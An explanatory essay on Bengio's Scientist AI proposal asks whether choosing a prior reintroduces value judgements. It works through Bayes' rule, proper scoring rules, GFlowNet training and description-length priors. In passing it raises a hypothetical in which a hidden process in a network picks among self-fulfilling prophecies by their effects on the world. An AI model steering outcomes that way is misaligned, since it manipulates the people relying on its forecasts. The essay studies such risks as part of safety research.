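# Does the choice of prior bring value judgements back into AI systems trained to infer truth?

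## What is a latent-truth objective, and where does the prior enter?

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text written by people. Further training then pushes it toward answers that people or automated checkers rate highly. Neither stage trains directly for truth, except where a checker can verify the answer, as with a sum or a computer program.

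A latent-truth objective is a training target that a system can fully optimize only by giving correct probabilities to facts the training data never show directly, such as whether a claim in a newspaper is right. Statisticians call such a hidden fact a latent variable. The best-known proposal with this kind of objective is Scientist AI, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and collaborators, many of them at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal.

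An AI system that pursues goals needs the right goals, and nobody has managed to specify them. A system that only estimates what is true seems not to need that specification. In *AI Scientists*, an early blog post on the idea, Bengio argued that such systems could completely avoid the alignment problem, which is the problem of making a machine's aims match human interests. But an estimate of a hidden fact depends on what the estimator assumed before seeing any data, and someone has to choose that assumption. The question is whether that choice brings value judgements back in.

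### One report about one drug

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, a LawZero essay, list "Will this drug effectively treat this pulmonary disease?" among the questions they want such a system to answer. Suppose the only evidence is a company's report that the drug works. Two hypotheses compete: the drug works, or it does not. (A hypothesis is a candidate account of how the world produces the data, precise enough to give the data a probability.)

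The calculation needs three numbers, and the ones below are purely illustrative. Say that one in ten drugs at this stage of testing works. That 10% is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the report comes in. Say also that a company with a working drug publishes a report like this one 80% of the time, and a company with a useless drug does so 20% of the time, through luck or selective reporting. Those two figures are likelihoods: the probability each hypothesis gives to the data that actually turned up. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data:

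P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The bottom term adds up prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, so that the posteriors sum to one. Here the top is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the bottom is 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so the probability that the drug works is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 31%.

A second analyst might start from 50%, perhaps because the drug closely resembles one that already works. The same report and the same rule then give 80%. A third analyst keeps the 10% prior but trusts drug companies more, puts false reports at 5% instead of 20%, and gets 64%.

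Strictly, the third case is a disagreement about the prior, although it looks like one about the likelihood. "The drug works" is an incomplete hypothesis because it doesn't specify how often companies announce successes they have not had. "The drug works, and one company in five with a useless drug announces a success" is closer to complete. Once hypotheses are that complete, each determines its own likelihood, and the only remaining choice is the prior, which is how much probability to give to effective drugs and how much to honest companies.

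### What people write and what is true

The 0.26 at the bottom of the sum is the probability that a company with a drug at this stage publishes such a report at all. A system that predicts text is trained to estimate that number, while a system with a latent-truth objective is trained to estimate the 31%. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the same distinction for language models, whose internal probabilities measure how likely one continuation of a text is compared with another, not how likely the claim in the text is to be true.

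The gap widens when claims get copied. If a hundred websites repeat the company's press release, a text predictor should raise its probability that the next website will repeat it. The probability that the drug works should barely move, since the copies would have appeared whether or not it works. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model that learns to reproduce such text comes to output it as fact, whereas a model that treats each instance as evidence about its author learns mostly about the people who wrote it.

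A drawback of aiming at the hidden fact is that we never observe it directly. A forecast about reports can be checked against the next report, but even a second trial of the drug yields only measurements, from which somebody still has to infer the drug's effect using a prior.

### Scientist AI in outline

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out Scientist AI as a research plan, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the central part of that plan into definitions and theorems. In the 2026 paper, every valid statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code names a variable that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" are valid statements, but "Red is the best color"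 is not.

The training data are converted in a similar way. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter as factual statements. Nearly everything else enters as a communication act, which records that someone asserted something, along with the source, venue and date, without endorsing the assertion. The drug company's announcement would enter as the fact that the company made it. The objective is called a latent-truth objective because the system, when explaining a communication act, must include the truth of the claim among its latent variables. Training therefore makes the network learn a probability for "the drug works" that is separate from its forecast of what companies say.

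The network at the centre is the Predictor. For a statement y and a context x, it returns an estimate of

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is the prior. The hypotheses behind the formula are causal models, in effect programs that specify how each variable depends on others. The ideal answer to a query averages the answers of all these models, each weighted by its posterior. Bengio and colleagues require a prior above zero for every model in the class and assume realizability, meaning that the class contains at least one correct model. For the prior itself they suggest one that favours short descriptions. Bengio gave the plain version in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast: the target is the predictor that "fits the data and has a small description length".

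The prior has a larger role here than in the drug example, because its preference for brevity helps determine what the probabilities are about, as well as how large they are. The data don't guarantee that the variable "the drug works" has its intended meaning in the network. It might instead mean something close, such as "most doctors would call the drug effective". Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to count against such a meaning because it makes the overall explanation of the data longer and less unified, but they describe this as a premise that needs empirical checking. Bengio and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 against theories that contain a hidden agenda, which take more bits to write down.

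A guardrail around the Predictor blocks an output when the estimated probability that it will cause harm is too high. In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely the release is to cause an outcome that the designers have marked as harmful, and compares this with the risk of withholding it. The estimated risk of harm from release is 30%, so the system returns no prediction.

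Human values enter the guardrail openly. People must decide which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk is too much, and Bengio and colleagues call the first of these a "normative decision" that humans should make. The claim to neutrality therefore covers the Predictor and its training, but not the guardrail's settings.

All of this is still a design. In November 2026, Be Giant said that Mila, the Montreal research institute where much of this work began, was building the system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for converting the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. For now, arguments about the prior concern the target of training, because there is no trained system whose answers anyone could inspect.

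### A unique answer, according to the world model

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues promised that every query would have a "unique correct probability (according to the world model)". They propose a training objective with a single best solution, so that more computing power brings the network closer to one definite number. The 2026 paper requires this objective to be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. The mathematics behind the promise is sound, but the answer is not unique when the condition in a query has probability zero. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. The system is meant to detect and reject such queries.

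They want a single correct answer for safety. If several answers scored equally well, some hidden process in the network could choose among them by their effects on the world, for instance by picking the more convenient of two self-fulfilling prophecies.

For human values, by contrast, Bengio and colleagues say it appears impossible to state formally where right behaviour ends and wrong behaviour begins without listing every case. Fornasiere and colleagues add that human values change and that people do not all share them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that in matters of people and society, no formula returns 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it does not. The proposal is therefore to describe harm in ordinary words and let the system spread its probability over the possible readings. A statement such as "torture is wrong" enters the data as a communication act, a record that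 somebody said it. Bengio and colleagues do not guarantee that the Predictor would converge on moral truth, if there is such a thing.

The proposal therefore appears to replace a target that nobody can write down with one that has a formula, but the new target depends on the prior. The world model is the posterior over theories, which is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled, so "correct according to the world model" means correct given the prior. Suppose two laboratories have the same data, the same network and unlimited computing power, but one starts with a 10% probability that the drug works and the other with 50%. Each would obtain a unique correct probability, 31% for the first and 80% for the second. A hospital that prescribes the drug only above 50% would give it to patients under the second system but not the first.

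The promise still has content, because once somebody has fixed the prior, the Predictor has no freedom in its target, which is the property the safety argument needs. The people who fix the prior have that freedom instead. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this by listing "a bad prior" among the things that can make the posterior wrong, and by requiring the prior to be neutral, meaning that it is chosen without regard to what the resulting predictions would bring about. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also left two questions open: which language to write theories in, since the length of a theory depends on it, and whether the Bayesian method is agnostic enough about the choice of theories.

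The question is whether this leftover freedom in choosing the prior is harmless. If so, the choice is a technical matter, much like choosing a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading probability forecasts that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Otherwise, choosing a prior resembles writing down human values, and the proposal still faces the difficulty it set out to avoid.

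### What "value-laden" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of "value-laden". People call a choice value-laden when logic and data do not determine it, when informed people dispute it, when it rests on epistemic values, or when it rests on non-epistemic ones. A prior can be value-laden in one of these senses but not in others.

The weakest of them is being unfixed by logic and data. The 2026 paper contains a pure case, a pair of causal models. In one, an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in the other the arrow is reversed. No observation can distinguish the two, so any split of the prior between them is a free choice, and nobody has a stake in it. Dispute is a separate matter, because two pharmacologists who want exactly the same things for patients may put the drug's prior at 5% and 30%, and a large trial may settle their disagreement.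 People may also all agree on a convention that no evidence supports.

Epistemic values are considerations that people think bear on truth or understanding, such as accuracy, simplicity or breadth of explanation. Bengio and colleagues rely on one when they appeal to Occam's razor to favour short theories, though people have long argued about whether simplicity tracks truth. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical. An official who sets the drug's prior at 1% because patients might abandon a better treatment for a useless one is letting the harm of an error affect an estimate of fact. The official could instead keep the prior at 10% and require a higher posterior before approving the drug. The moral judgement would then be in the approval threshold, where the guardrail design is meant to put it.

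Fornasiere and colleagues write that the questions and interests of human life rightly shape human science, citing the philosophers Helen Longino and Donna Haraway. They do not claim that human science keeps the two kinds of value apart. They argue for a disinterested machine on the narrower ground that nobody yet knows whether AI can bear the responsibility that comes with such partiality.

None of these complaints means that the system has a goal. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has a goal in this sense because it prefers winning to losing, and that goal is precise and undisputed. A Predictor with the official's 1% prior has a moral judgement built into its numbers but no goal. The distinction is less clear in their other example, a classifier that "artificially places twice as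 much weight on one class over another", which they count as having a preference. At the optimum, this weighting doubles the odds that the classifier gives to the favoured class, and doubling the prior odds would have the same effect. We therefore can't tell from the output alone whether the weight reflects a preference or an assumption, and have to know why somebody put it there.

Five tests make the comparison between priors, scoring rules and human values more exact. A choice passes the precision test if someone can write it down in a form that a machine can compute with, without further interpretation. It passes the uniqueness test if the stated requirements single out one candidate. The 10% prior passes the precision test but fails the uniqueness test, because nothing in the example ruled out 5% or 50%.

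The test of agreement is whether people who understand the matter settle on the same choice after hearing each other's reasons. The test of correction by evidence is whether further data would expose and repair a poor choice. The last test is how much damage a poor choice does while it stands, and to whom. A prior that is wrong by a factor of two may do no harm when there are data from a thousand trials, but it may do a great deal when a guardrail is used to assess a kind of accident that has never happened.

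## What does a proper scoring rule settle, and what does it leave to the prior?

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a penalty. Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of q, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The quadratic score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 and is now usually called the Brier score, is (q − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it stays dry. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who said 90% gets a quadratic score of 0.01 and a log score of 0.11 if it rains, and 0.81 and 2.30 if it doesn't.

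According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". The proof that the log score is such a rule takes a few lines. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but reports q. The penalty she expects is

L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and the slope of this curve is

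L′(q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The only report that minimises the expected penalty is therefore q = p. For the quadratic score, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p.

Statisticians call both rules strictly proper, because every report other than the honest one has a worse expected score. A rule that is merely proper allows ties. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% and reports q expects a score of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so she should report that rain is certain.

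Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show the damage an improper rule can do with real forecasts. They took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model, and asked how far to stretch the spread of the five runs to get a realistic margin of error. The runs were too close together, and all four proper rules they tried gave a wider spread the best score. The improper linear reward was highest when they shrank the spread to a twentieth, which amounts to claiming that the forecast is almost exact.

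In the proof, p was the forecaster's belief, but it can also be a frequency in the world. If it rains on 30% of the days that look a certain way to a network, the network gets its best average score by predicting 30% on those days. Waghmare and Ziegel give the general theorem that a rule is strictly proper exactly when only the true conditional distribution minimizes its expected penalty. Developers don't have to know p, because the network can learn it from outcomes, and with enough of them the prior stops affecting the answer. Language models learn to predict text this way, with the log score as the penalty on each next word. The same method would work for predicting whether a drug company will publish a favourable report. If one network predicts 26% and another predicts 50%, the outcomes for the next few hundred companies will show which is closer.

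### When nobody sees the answer

If nobody ever finds out whether the drug works, neither formula can be applied, because both need a value for y. Developers can still compute the prior times the likelihood for each hypothesis, which in the drug example is 0.08 for "it works" and 0.18 for "it doesn't". They can then compare the network's output with those numbers during training.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, do this. A GFlowNet builds an object piece by piece, such as a theory written one symbol at a time. Training pushes it to produce each object with a probability proportional to a number R that the developer supplies. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced one of the standard objectives. For a theory h that the network writes in a single step, it reduces to

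loss(h) = [log(Z × q(h)) − log R(h)]²

where q(h) is the network's probability for h and Z is one extra number that the network learns. Suppose the loss is zero for every theory. Then Z × q(h) = R(h) for all of them. The probabilities q(h) sum to one, so Z must equal the sum of all the R(h). If R is prior times likelihood, that sum is the bottom line of Bayes' rule, and q is the posterior. In the drug example the network ends with Z = 0.26 and probabilities of 31% and 69%, although nobody has told it anything about whether the drug works.

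*Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) states that a zero average loss guarantees this only if training gives every possible path a positive chance of being sampled. If training never samples a theory, the network's errors about that theory add nothing to the loss, however large they are. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter.

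It is also hard to tell how closely a trained network matches its target distribution. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the size of the average loss to the mismatch between the two. But the target usually covers far too many objects to list, and *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) warns that many GFlowNets may produce low-scoring objects too often without their users noticing. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists finding an efficient way to check the match as an open problem.

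According to Bengio and colleagues, an advantage of this kind of training is that computing power, rather than the supply of data, limits its accuracy. The network can keep generating theories and comparing its probabilities with the formula for as long as the developer pays for the computation. The extra training brings the network closer to what the prior and the existing data imply, but it adds no information about the drug.

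The 2026 design for Scientist AI does not commit itself to GFlowNets. It accepts any training objective J that meets Requirement 3.34, the condition that only the posterior has a loss of zero:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

Here Q is a complete set of answers, one for each query on a fixed list, and Pₙ is the set that the posterior gives. A trainable network's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the network can approach a posterior value of exactly 0 or 1 but never reach it.

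A proper scoring rule can meet the requirement if the posterior determines the probability of each outcome, as the weather did in the forecasting example. For each query, the expected log penalty of the network's answer is calculated as if the statement were true with the probability that Pₙ gives it, and the expected penalty of the posterior's own answer is subtracted. The score is a weighted average of these differences over all the queries, with every weight positive. By the proof above, it is zero only if the network's answers all match Pₙ. Nobody can compute Pₙ for a large system, so GFlowNet-style methods are attractive because they need only the prior times the likelihood.

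The algebra is the same as for rain, but p now depends on the prior. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"), Bengio described the target as the posterior "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior". A different prior gives a different Pₙ, so a different network gets a loss of zero.

### Two perfect scores and two answers

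Suppose the company's report turns out to be false, and we want to know whether the head of research knew this when she signed it. Bengio and colleagues count people's intentions and beliefs among the things that no dataset can contain directly. Theory A is that she believed the report, and theory B is that she knew it was false. Suppose both theories give the same probability to every email, laboratory notebook and interview that anyone could ever collect, which makes them observationally equivalent.

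One laboratory starts with a prior of 0.8 for theory A, and another starts with 0.2. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow here in terms of odds:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The last ratio is 1 for any data. The first laboratory starts at odds of 4 to 1 and stays there, so its posterior is 0.8 after ten documents or ten billion. The second laboratory's posterior stays at 0.2. Each laboratory trains a network on its own objective, and both networks reach a loss of zero, the first by answering 0.8 and the second 0.2.

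If the laboratories exchange networks, each network has a loss on this query by the other laboratory's standard. The loss is 0.83 for both networks with an objective built from the log score, and 0.36 with one built from the quadratic score. No forecasting contest could settle the disagreement, because the two networks give the same probability to every future document. Each of those probabilities is a weighted average of two equal numbers, so changing the weights doesn't change it.

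Strict equivalence is an idealization, since people who lie usually leave some trace. How quickly a faint trace can overcome a prior is a question for later. Still, this example matters more in practice than the pair of models about kilograms and pounds, because a court or a guardrail may have to judge whether someone like the head of research is acting in bad faith.

The accuracy guarantees in the 2026 paper do not close this gap. Under one of them, called epistemic caution, a Predictor with enough training will almost never be highly confident where the posterior is not. This guarantee judges the Predictor's confidence against the posterior, so if a laboratory gave theory A a prior of 0.999, its Predictor would assign A a probability of 99.9% indefinitely and still count as cautious.

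Bengio and colleagues also give a guarantee for statements such as "the posterior probability of theory A lies between 0.75 and 0.85". They point out that such a statement is mathematically either true or false, even when nobody can observe the fact it refers to, so a Predictor with enough computing power can learn to answer it correctly. The statement is true in the first laboratory and false in the second, but neither laboratory has made a mistake, because "the posterior" means a different function in each.

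The laboratories could test their networks on cases where the truth becomes known, through a whistleblower or a trial. Those cases have a known outcome y, so an ordinary proper score applies. But to extend the result to cases where the truth never becomes known, we have to assume that they resemble the ones in the test set. Companies that hide things well will be rare in that set, and an estimate of how rare is again part of the prior.

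### Priors that can be scored

Most priors can be scored through their predictions, because a prior combined with its theories gives a probability for the next observation. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed comparing models this way and called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". Each model forecasts the first observation, then the second given the first, and so on, and its score is the sum of the penalties. According to Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, this differs from cross-validation in that each model forecasts each outcome exactly once, using only earlier data. The early forecasts, which depend most on the prior, therefore count in full.

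With the log score the total has a simple meaning. The probability of a whole dataset is a product of one-step forecasts:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The negative logarithm of the left side is therefore the sum of the log penalties on the right. The model that assigned the data the highest probability is thus the one with the lowest total log penalty, as *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two models assigned to the data, and its logarithm is the difference between their total log penalties. Gneiting and Raftery trace this observation to the statistician I. J. Good, who called that logarithm the weight of evidence.

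The two analysts thought that 10% and 50% of drugs at this stage work. With reporting rates of 80% for drugs that work and 20% for drugs that don't, as before, the first expects 26% of all companies to publish a favourable report and the second expects 50%. If 26 out of 100 companies do, the first analyst's total penalty is 57.3 and the second's is 69.3. The difference of 12 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 160,000 to 1 in favour of the first analyst, even though nobody has learned whether any particular drug works.

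Another analyst thinks that 20% of such drugs work and that companies are more honest, publishing false reports for only 12.5% of useless drugs. This analyst expects a share of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.26 to publish, the same as the first analyst, so the two will receive equal penalties on every report. But when a report appears, the first analyst gives the drug a 31% chance of working and the new one gives it 62%, which puts them on opposite sides of the hospital's 50% threshold. Clinical trials could distinguish between the two analysts, but more reports could not, because a score tests a prior only where the prior changes the forecast of something people later observe.

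Even where the scores differ, choosing the model with the lower score requires assumptions. *Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) points out that this is the correct Bayesian decision if the two models start out equally probable and both possible mistakes are equally bad. Someone who began with odds of a million to one in favour of the 50% analyst would still favour that analyst after the hundred companies, at about six to one. Choosing between priors by their scores therefore requires a further prior, though a large enough difference in score will outweigh any reasonable choice of it.

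The comment was a reply to *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), in which Dawid and Monica Musio compared models by proper rules other than the log score. They did so because some standard priors spread their weight over an infinite range and don't sum to one, which makes Bayes factors break down. Accumulating a different score avoids the problem. According to the comment, this works but gives up the coherence of Bayesian inference, which depends on the likelihood and hence on the log score.

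### Are the scoring rules themselves settled?

A scoring rule is a formula, so it passes the precision test, but requiring it to be proper leaves infinitely many to choose from. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every strictly convex function, subject to mild conditions, generates a strictly proper rule. The choice makes no difference at the optimum, because every strictly proper rule gives its best expected score at q = p. Away from the optimum, two rules can rank the same two forecasters in opposite orders, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this remains true with infinite data.

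Two proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasts of a rare event differently. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000. Suppose one forecaster says 1 in 10,000 and another says 3 in 1,000. The quadratic score favours the first forecaster because it depends on the absolute gap, which is smaller for that forecast. The log score is sensitive to ratios, and the first forecaster is out by a factor of ten while the second is out by a factor of three. It favours the second, whose expected excess penalty is 0.0009 compared with 0.0014 for the first. According to the paper, the quadratic score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous. For a guardrail that estimates the risk of a catastrophe, the main danger is overconfidence that nothing will happen.

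The quadratic and log scores reflect different assumptions about what people will use the forecasts for. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes elementary scoring rules that each correspond to one decision threshold. A threshold of 1%, for example, suits someone for whom a missed event is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Under mild conditions, proper rules for yes-or-no events are weighted mixtures of these elementary rules. The quadratic score weights every threshold equally, whereas the log score weights a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of 50%. Choosing between them is therefore partly a non-epistemic value judgement about which errors matter.

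*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues for the log score because it is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what actually happened, and because people can read it directly as bits of information. Gneiting and Raftery consider the first reason debatable, since weather forecasters often want to give credit for a near miss. They also find the log score harsh on forecasts that gave a low probability to what then happened, which makes it very sensitive to a few extreme cases. The first reason doesn't favour the log score for Scientist AI's true-or-false statements, because with only two outcomes the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every rule depends solely on the probability of what happened. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes a more relevant difference. When two forecasts miss the true probability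 by the same amount in opposite directions, the quadratic score rates them equally, while the log score gives the less confident one a better rating.

In the sea-level pressure data, all four proper rules showed that the spread was too narrow, but the best stretching factor ranged from 1.62 to 2.41, the figure for the log score. The factors differed because no single one could make those forecasts perfect. A Predictor with limited computing power will also be imperfect, and Requirement 3.34 leaves the formula for J open, so whoever picks the formula influences which errors remain. That influence fades as training improves, because every permitted objective has the same best answer for a given prior. The two laboratories that disagree about the head of research already have the best answers for their priors, so replacing the log score with the quadratic score would not change their networks'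 outputs of 0.8 and 0.2.

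## How does a description-length prior work, and which language does it count in?

The two laboratories that disagreed about the head of research picked their priors of 0.8 and 0.2 by hand. A description-length prior is instead calculated from the length of each hypothesis when written as a string of bits. A hypothesis with a description of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

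### From bit strings to probabilities

Some ways of writing hypotheses in bits don't give a usable prior. If every string of bits named a hypothesis, there would be two one-bit strings with a weight of 1/2 each, four two-bit strings with a weight of 1/4 each, and so on. The weights at each length would add up to 1, so the total over all lengths would be infinite.

The standard remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no complete description is the beginning of another. One such code for four hypotheses is 0, 10, 110, 111. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the tosses begin with a particular description of L bits with probability 2^−L. They can't begin with two different descriptions from a prefix-free code, so these probabilities add up to at most one, a result called Kraft's inequality.

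The four descriptions above get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly one. Without the last hypothesis the total would be 7/8, and dividing each weight by 7/8 would give a proper prior of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. This division, called normalisation, does not change the odds between any two hypotheses. These odds depend only on the difference in length, so a theory ten bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of 2^10, or 1,024 to 1.

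A prior can also be turned into a code, because a hypothesis with probability p can have a description of about −log₂ p bits. For the analyst who gave the drug a 10% chance of working, the lengths round up to four bits for "it works" and one for "it doesn't", so the descriptions could be 1000 and 0. Their normalised weights are 11% and 89%, close to the analyst's prior. The analyst who began at 50% can use the descriptions 1 and 0. Both analysts can truthfully claim to favour short descriptions. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) notes that simplicity is relative to a code in exactly the way that high probability is relative to a distribution.

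### Solomonoff's prior and minimum description length

In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that was meant to cover every pattern a computer could produce. His hypotheses are programs for a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer if it gets the right instructions. The prior probability of a string of data x is

M(x) = sum of 2^−length(p) over the programs p whose output begins with x

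where the sum leaves out any program that merely adds unnecessary bits to another one on the list. M(x) is roughly the chance that the machine would print x if its program came from coin tosses.

Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a Solomonoff prior gives data a high probability if a short program produces them or if many programs do. Neth's example is a string that begins with ten zeros. In the programming language Python, two short lines can print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and is several times as long. A Solomonoff prior based on Python should therefore predict another zero.

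Some programs stop printing partway, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one, and users have to renormalise them. More seriously, no algorithm can compute M, because that would require knowing which programs will never print anything more. Users therefore have to approximate M, for example by giving up on programs that run too long.

A description-length prior is attractive because it applies so widely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that computable processes include essentially any conceivable natural environment. If one of them generates the data, then with probability one the predictions converge on the correct probabilities.

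Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen developed for statistics, uses the same arithmetic to choose one hypothesis. In its simplest form it selects the h with the smallest value of

L(h) + L(data | h), where L(data | h) = −log₂ P(data | h)

Minimum description length adds the length of a hypothesis, L(h), to the number of bits needed to record the data for somebody who already has the hypothesis, and selects the hypothesis with the smallest sum. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that the method therefore minimises more than the length of the hypothesis. Two raised to minus the sum is 2^−L(h) × P(data | h), or prior times likelihood, so the selected hypothesis has the highest posterior. Solomonoff's method keeps all the hypotheses and averages their predictions. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*,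 says minimum description length can be viewed as a computable approximation to Solomonoff's method that is less powerful and less general.

Penalising length helps in practice when data are scarce. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) fitted degree-20 polynomials to twelve data points. Ordinary training produced curves that bent to follow individual points, even in an idealised run that used 1,000 extra points to decide when to stop training. A method that penalised both the length of the description and the information taken from the data found much simpler curves, and its uncertainty grew outside the range of the data, as it should.

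### What Bengio proposes

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* applied this idea to safety in 2024. Hypotheses would be computer programs of any size, and the prior would be proportional to 2^−L, where L is the program's length "in some language". Bengio also wanted the prior to favour causal explanations, because they remain accurate when people or machines intervene in the world.

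Bengio and colleagues keep the formula in their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, but leave open the "important question" of which language to use. They set no upper limit on length, so the prior makes long theories improbable without excluding them.

They also describe a penalty that is not in the formula. The network has to estimate how well each theory explains the data, and with limited computing power it will tend to underestimate this for theories that require a lot of computation. Quantum physics is short to write down, but nobody can use its equations directly to predict the behaviour of a large molecule. A real system would therefore give chemistry more weight for that job, although chemistry takes more bits to write down. In practice, a theory's weight would depend only partly on its length, but length is the part that the designers set deliberately.

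### A constant that can be any size

The usual defence against the charge of arbitrariness is the invariance theorem. Let L₁(h) and L₂(h) be the lengths of the shortest descriptions of h in two universal languages. Then for some number c,

|L₁(h) − L₂(h)| ≤ c for every hypothesis h

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives a version of the proof. An interpreter is a program written in one language that runs programs written in another. Any description in the first language becomes a description in the second when it is preceded by an interpreter for the first language written in the second. This makes the description longer by the length of the interpreter. The same construction works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, so c depends on the two languages but not on h.

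If description lengths in two languages differ by at most 1,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a billion-bit description. But the odds between two theories depend on the difference between their description lengths, so a change of a few bits can alter those odds greatly.

Theory A is that the head of research who signed the false report believed it, and theory B is that she knew it was false. If the shortest descriptions in one language take 100 bits for A and 110 for B, the prior odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of A. If they take 112 bits for A and 100 for B in a second language, the odds are 2^12, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of B.

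| | Theory A | Theory B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 100 bits | 110 bits | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| Second language | 112 bits | 100 bits | 4,096 to 1 for B |

Neither length has changed by more than 12 bits, so the example satisfies the invariance theorem with a c of only 12. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes thousands of bits. The two theories give the same probability for any possible document, so reading documents never changes the odds. If these are the only two theories, the first laboratory would put the chance that she lied at 0.1%, and the second at 99.98%.

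The effect can be far larger. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string s made by a million coin tosses. The machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. Müller then builds a second machine that prints s if its input is 0. If its input starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the first machine would. The second machine is also universal and needs only one extra bit to run any of the first machine's programs, but it gives s a probability of more than one half.

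It therefore matters whether a laboratory chooses its language before or after seeing the data. If two laboratories fix their languages first and then collect data indefinitely, c stays the same as the data grow. But Muhlstein shows that after any finite amount of data, there is always a language that ranks the theories still consistent with the data in whatever order somebody wants. Sterkenburg makes the same point about a single given sequence, for which the difference between two machines "can be literally anything". Committing to a language before training would at least prevent a laboratory from choosing one to suit the answer, but c could still be large for the questions it cares about.

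### Grue, and the search for a natural machine

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 example of the colour "grue" shows the problem with choosing the simplest language. An emerald is grue if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colours for the next emerald.

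In English the first theory looks simpler, because "grue" needs a definition that mentions observation. But another language could have "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words, where bleen things are blue if already observed and green if not. Its speakers would have to define "green" as grue if observed and bleen if not. Speakers of each language can therefore prove that their own theory is shorter. Neth makes the same argument about the ten zeros. On a "gruesome" machine, which has a built-in command for printing some zeros and then ones, the switching sequence is the simpler one.

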